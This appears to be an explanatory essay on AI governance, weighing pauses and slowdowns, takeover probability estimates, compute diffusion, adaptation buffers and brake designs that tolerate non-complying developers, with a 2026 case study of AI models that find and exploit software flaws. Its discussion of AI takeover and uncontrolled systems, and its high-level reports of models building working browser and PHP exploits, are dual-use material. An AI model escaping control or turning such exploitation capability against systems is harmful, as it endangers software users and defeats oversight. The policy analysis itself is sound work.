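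The last row assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate the other threats. The 11-year figure is somewhat too long, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged. But Bostrom's case for a short wait depends heavily on the death rate and on leaving out future generations. Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if everyone could stop and restart without other downsides, but doubts that countries could keep up a pause for decades.

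Bostrom finds that people who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better as well as longer. The old, sick and poor have more to gain from hurrying. Waiting would also do more harm if existing AI makes pandemics or wars more likely, and less if medicine finds a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. Grace thinks narrower AI could help find such treatments. Rodriguez adds that a slowdown would delay only some of AI's benefits, because people would keep the models they already have, which could still do a great deal for science and medicine.

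In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic called the paper a calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it to support going faster. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse considering only existing people as his overall view, but that it could be part of a more complicated one. The paper says that it doesn't support any particular policy. It is good evidence that delay has serious downsides, but not that they outweigh the benefits.

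### Pausing or pacing

The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland says this would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the US lead, so the group considers an international agreement probably necessary.

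Amodei opposes a halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small.

The year or two Amodei wants is longer than the lead he thinks American companies usually have over Chinese ones. America could take that long without losing its lead only if China slowed down too, or if chip controls and better security lengthened it. Amodei supports such measures, so his position is consistent, but it depends on them working. If safety research needs many years, as the AI Futures Project believes, pacing by American companies won't be enough even if the measures work.

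### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Without a slowdown, he sees a one in three chance that AI able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its own models getting out of control from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's rating covers its models at the time, whereas Christiano's estimates are about AI that might come next.

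After METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, forecasters at the AI Futures Project all moved their predictions of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, according to thezvi, who puts the chance of one arriving that year somewhat below 50%. The magazine Mother Jones points out that Anthropic withheld the most important data behind METR's finding. OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. If OpenAI's figures are the better guide, there may be more time to prepare, and a pause now would be less urgent.

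People also disagree about how much safety each added month would bring. Amodei expects large gains from a year or two with today's models, while Bostrom expects the largest gains once far more powerful models exist. Nobody has measured how quickly research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the 10% and 50% in the table above are only illustrations.

The value of a slowdown also depends on who leads if the cautious stop. Suppose that a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by *a* percentage points if the same developer stays in front. With probability *b*, it instead hands the lead to a developer whose AI is *c* points more dangerous, and it also exposes humanity to *m* points of other risk. The delay lowers the total risk if

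*a* > *bc* + *m*.

With *a* at 2, *c* at 15 and *m* at 0.1, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead to the more dangerous developer is below about 13%. A slowdown that also binds that developer can therefore be worthwhile even when the same slowdown by one side would not be.

Finally, people weigh future lives differently. Someone who cares only about people alive today may accept a fairly high risk from AI if it could save those who would otherwise die of old age. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live will accept far more delay for a small improvement in humanity's chances. Even if better evidence about AI led them to similar estimates of the danger, they might still disagree about how long to wait.

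## Braking plans that allow for developers who do not comply

Planners who expect some developers not to comply can't promise to prevent a dangerous AI capability from ever being developed. They can try to ensure that it appears first at a company governments are monitoring, and then prepare for when everyone else has it. How well this works depends on how long others take to catch up and what people get done in the meantime.

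### Why large developers usually get there first

The main argument for expecting such a gap comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, an investment of *i* dollars buys *f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p*:

*p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*)).

Chips and algorithms improve, so the same performance costs less each year and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. There is also a performance effect: the same money buys better performance each year. Small developers therefore reach the performance that large developers had earlier, while the large developers move ahead.

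Suppose that an ability costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls threefold a year. A group with $10 million can afford it in about four years, and an individual with $10,000 in about ten. By the time the group can afford it, $1 billion buys a training run that would cost $100 billion today. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the group needs only two years and the individual five.

This assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone learns of improvements at the same time, and that people use only models they trained themselves. In practice, large developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap, but others close it at once when they use published or stolen weights.

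If the argument is right, most dangerous abilities will appear first in the largest models, and a government can watch the few companies that train them. But some specialised models need little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about four hours. A discovery that let developers train general-purpose AI with as little compute would remove the large developers' head start altogether.

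The gap also closes where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves accuracy. If a dangerous ability has a ceiling like this, small developers will eventually match the leaders. A large developer that gets there first may not realise it, and its users could discover the danger before it does.

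A slowdown can also narrow the gap between when the leading developers gain an ability and when their followers do. This happens if only the leaders slow down and the followers don't depend on them, because only the leaders are delayed. If the followers mostly copy the leaders, they are delayed too, and the gap remains.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this gap an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences in advance.

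Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Frontier models always need huge clusters, so controls on chips can limit who builds them. A fixed ability keeps getting cheaper after someone first achieves it. Toner compares controlling one to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Although real bombs still need enriched uranium, stopping their spread has taken decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out.

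Toner would therefore accept that a given AI ability will spread, and would use the time before it does to prepare defenses, many of which don't involve AI. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and monitor for outbreaks. Against cyberattacks, they could help power and water companies improve their security and plan how to recover from a major attack.

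The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the ability, so better forecasting lengthens it. Delaying the ability's spread also lengthens it, and Toner supports limited efforts to do that, such as keeping new frontier models private for months or years.

The effect of a slowdown on defenders' time to prepare depends on whether that time is counted from when experts foresee a new ability or from when the leading developers achieve it. Suppose experts foresee a new hacking ability a year before the leaders achieve it, and it spreads six months after that. Defenders have 18 months from the forecast. If all developers slow down by six months, defenders have two years. If only the leaders slow down, defenders still have 18 months, but they lose the six months in which only trusted people could use the new model. Those six months may be the most valuable, because defenders can use the model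 itself to look for weaknesses.

### What happened to the buffer in 2026

The clearest test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software. It did this through Project Glasswing, and committed $100 million in credits to pay for their use of the model.

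For the buffer to work, someone must find each flaw, check that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software, write a fix, and get users to install it, all before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on progress after about six weeks:

| Step | Progress by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws | About 50 partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in their own software; the model rated another 6,202 as serious in open-source projects |
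| Checking them | Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202; 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious |
| Telling maintainers | Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws, and 827 more were waiting |
| Writing fixes | Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 |

Finding flaws had become easy, but people could not fix them as quickly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Few flaws had been fixed, partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Companies with paid staff did much better. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports fixes for 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser.

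The buffer ended sooner than some specialists expected. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also quoted Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, as saying that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It published the weights after selected security partners had tested the model for two weeks (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In Anthropic's own tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026).

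Less than five months passed between the announcement and the release of open weights, although GLM-5.3 was somewhat further behind on broader tests. Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks, the average time maintainers needed to fix one serious flaw.

AI has also made the last step, installing the fix, more urgent. Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs, and working out an attack from it used to take weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes a test in which Mythos Preview studied 18 Firefox fixes and built eight working attacks in about 12 hours. It finished one of them 18 days before users could install the repaired browser. In the autumn, Epoch AI tried something similar with GLM-5.3, which defeated all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to iXBT's *Открытая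 ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each attack cost about $1,000. The same approach failed on Chrome after Epoch AI spent about $100,000.

Mozilla fixed the previously unknown flaw that the attacks relied on. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that an attacker usually has to break through two layers of Firefox's defences. Mozilla now plans to stagger its fixes so that clues about both layers aren't public at the same time.

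In another case, the interval was too short for the steps. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers at the company Calif, working partly with OpenAI's models, found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and built attacks in early August. PHP's developers released a fix 11 weeks later, on 21 October. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how details had leaked by then and volunteers were doing much of the repair work. The internet company Cloudflare saw millions of attempted attacks, and Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

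In *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security company Hacktron found that successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. The worst confirmed campaign took control of 24 firewalls in four countries. Hacktron also found that frontier models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target within hours, while the open models it tested could not, so defenders still had some lead in this skill. Attackers had more success against Plex, a media server. They were still breaking into Plex servers in October because many owners hadn't installed the fixes its developer had released in early August.

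Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 caused these attacks, and the autumn's surge of discoveries came largely from defenders with frontier models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. By the end of October, Lambert was less sure about "fine" but still expected an expensive, turbulent period rather than a disaster. The evidence so far fits that expectation, though criminals have had only two months to adopt the new tool. The buffer gave well-staffed companies time to fix a great deal, but it was too short for volunteers and for people who rarely update their software.

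### Three designs compared

A government that expects holdouts could slow only the largest developers, speed up protective technology, or decide in advance when to tighten or release a brake. It could also combine these approaches, since each fails in different circumstances.

| Design | Holdouts it tolerates | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow only the largest developers | Enthusiasts, universities and small companies | A large company or state that refuses; a cheap route to a dangerous ability; open or stolen weights |
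| Speed up protective technology | Any, while defences stay ahead of them | Attacks that are much easier than defence; defences that nobody installs |
| Set conditions in advance | Rivals whose progress outsiders can measure | Secret progress; dangers that tests miss |

Exempting small developers makes a brake less expensive and protects people's privacy. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, and regularly reviewing which hardware the controls cover. The reviews are essential because a given ability takes less compute each year, which puts it within reach of more developers (the access effect). Suppose a law exempts anyone using less than a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous ability needs today. If that requirement falls to a third each year, exempt developers could build the ability after about four years. The government can keep lowering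 the limit, but Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to build it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting what developers build and how it spreads gets harder as the number of developers grows. It recommends also reducing the harm that an ability does once it has spread. Expected harm is roughly the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage a success does. Restrictions on access mostly reduce the number of attacks, while protective technology reduces the other two. For example, Cloudflare started blocking the PHP attacks about nine hours before the flaws became public, which made each attempt less likely to work. But if wider access produces ten times as many attacks, defences have to cut the expected harm from each attack to a tenth to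 keep the total constant.

Unlike a limit on training, protective technology can work against a holdout that nobody has found. But Pilz and colleagues expect that governments may have to pay companies to develop it. An AI that defends a network may also need deep access to it and the freedom to act without waiting for a person, which creates new risks. Protecting people from manipulation by AI could mean reading their private messages.

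Delaying a new model's public release lets defenders use it before attackers can, as in Project Glasswing, whereas stopping all training would keep it from both groups. Stopping training may still be right if the model itself is the danger, but it is a poor way to help people fix software.

Setting conditions in advance would make a brake more predictable. Lawfare criticises the American government's current reviews of new models for their unknown standards and obscure rules, and doubts that such a process can reliably make AI safer. A better process might tighten the brake when a model can do most AI research unaided, or when open models get within three months of the frontier. It might allow wide release of a hacking model once maintainers have fixed 90% of the serious flaws it found. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 14% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

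But Z.ai wasn't bound by any such condition and published its weights. The conditions therefore have to cover what happens when a holdout releases a comparable model first. Once anyone can download a model with the same ability, withholding a similar one from ordinary customers protects less and may leave defenders worse off. This is a reason to release the withheld model, but not to lift a limit on training the next one, which could be much more dangerous. If every advance by a holdout automatically freed the leading developers from their limits, the least cautious developer would set the pace for all of them.

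The conditions are also only as reliable as the measurements behind them. Barnett points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk. When the results are unclear, whether the brake ends depends on the default. It will sometimes end too soon if someone has to prove danger to keep it in place, and it may never end if someone has to prove safety to lift it. Conditions based on countable things, such as chips, months of lead or flaws fixed, are less closely tied to danger but harder to dispute.

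### When one failure is too many

All these designs accept that some holdouts will eventually have dangerous AI. This is tolerable for most cyberattacks, because people can repair the damage. It is much harder to accept if a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm, because tolerating holdouts then only postpones the disaster unless something else removes the danger in the meantime.

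Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some holdout builds such a system. The chance that this has happened at least once is 40% after ten years and 64% after 20. Defences that contain nine in ten of these systems cut the 20-year chance of an uncontained one to about 10%, but that chance still rises to 39% over a century. The cumulative risk stays low only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk starts at 5% and shrinks by a fifth every year, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 22%.

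Pilz and colleagues accept that careful leaders can't solve this alone. Even if the leaders recognise that a model would be uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, the access effect gradually lets others build one. A holdout that regretted building such a model couldn't easily prove that every copy was deleted because, as Barnett explains, ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips. Toner says adaptation buffers are meant to address misuse, and is much less confident that adapting as we go would work against machines more capable than people.

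Optimists think defences could make the yearly risk fall fast enough. The leaders would have better models than any small holdout and far more chips to run them on, so they could find and repair weaknesses before a rogue system exploited them. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw, which months of skilled work could uncover. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find them too, and may eventually win. On this view, it helps if a careful developer builds powerful AI early and makes it safe, because that AI can then contain less careful developers.

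The reply is that this works only where defence is about as easy as attack. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. A state or large company that refused to slow down could also have plenty of chips and a model nearly as good as the leaders'. Most importantly, the leaders must be able to control their own AI before they can rely on it to contain anyone else's, since otherwise it is just another uncontrolled system. If they slow down to learn how, their advantage over the holdouts may shrink. The plan therefore depends on the leaders learning to control their AI before the nearest holdout catches up, and anyone who doubts they can do so must also look for a way to stop the holdouts.
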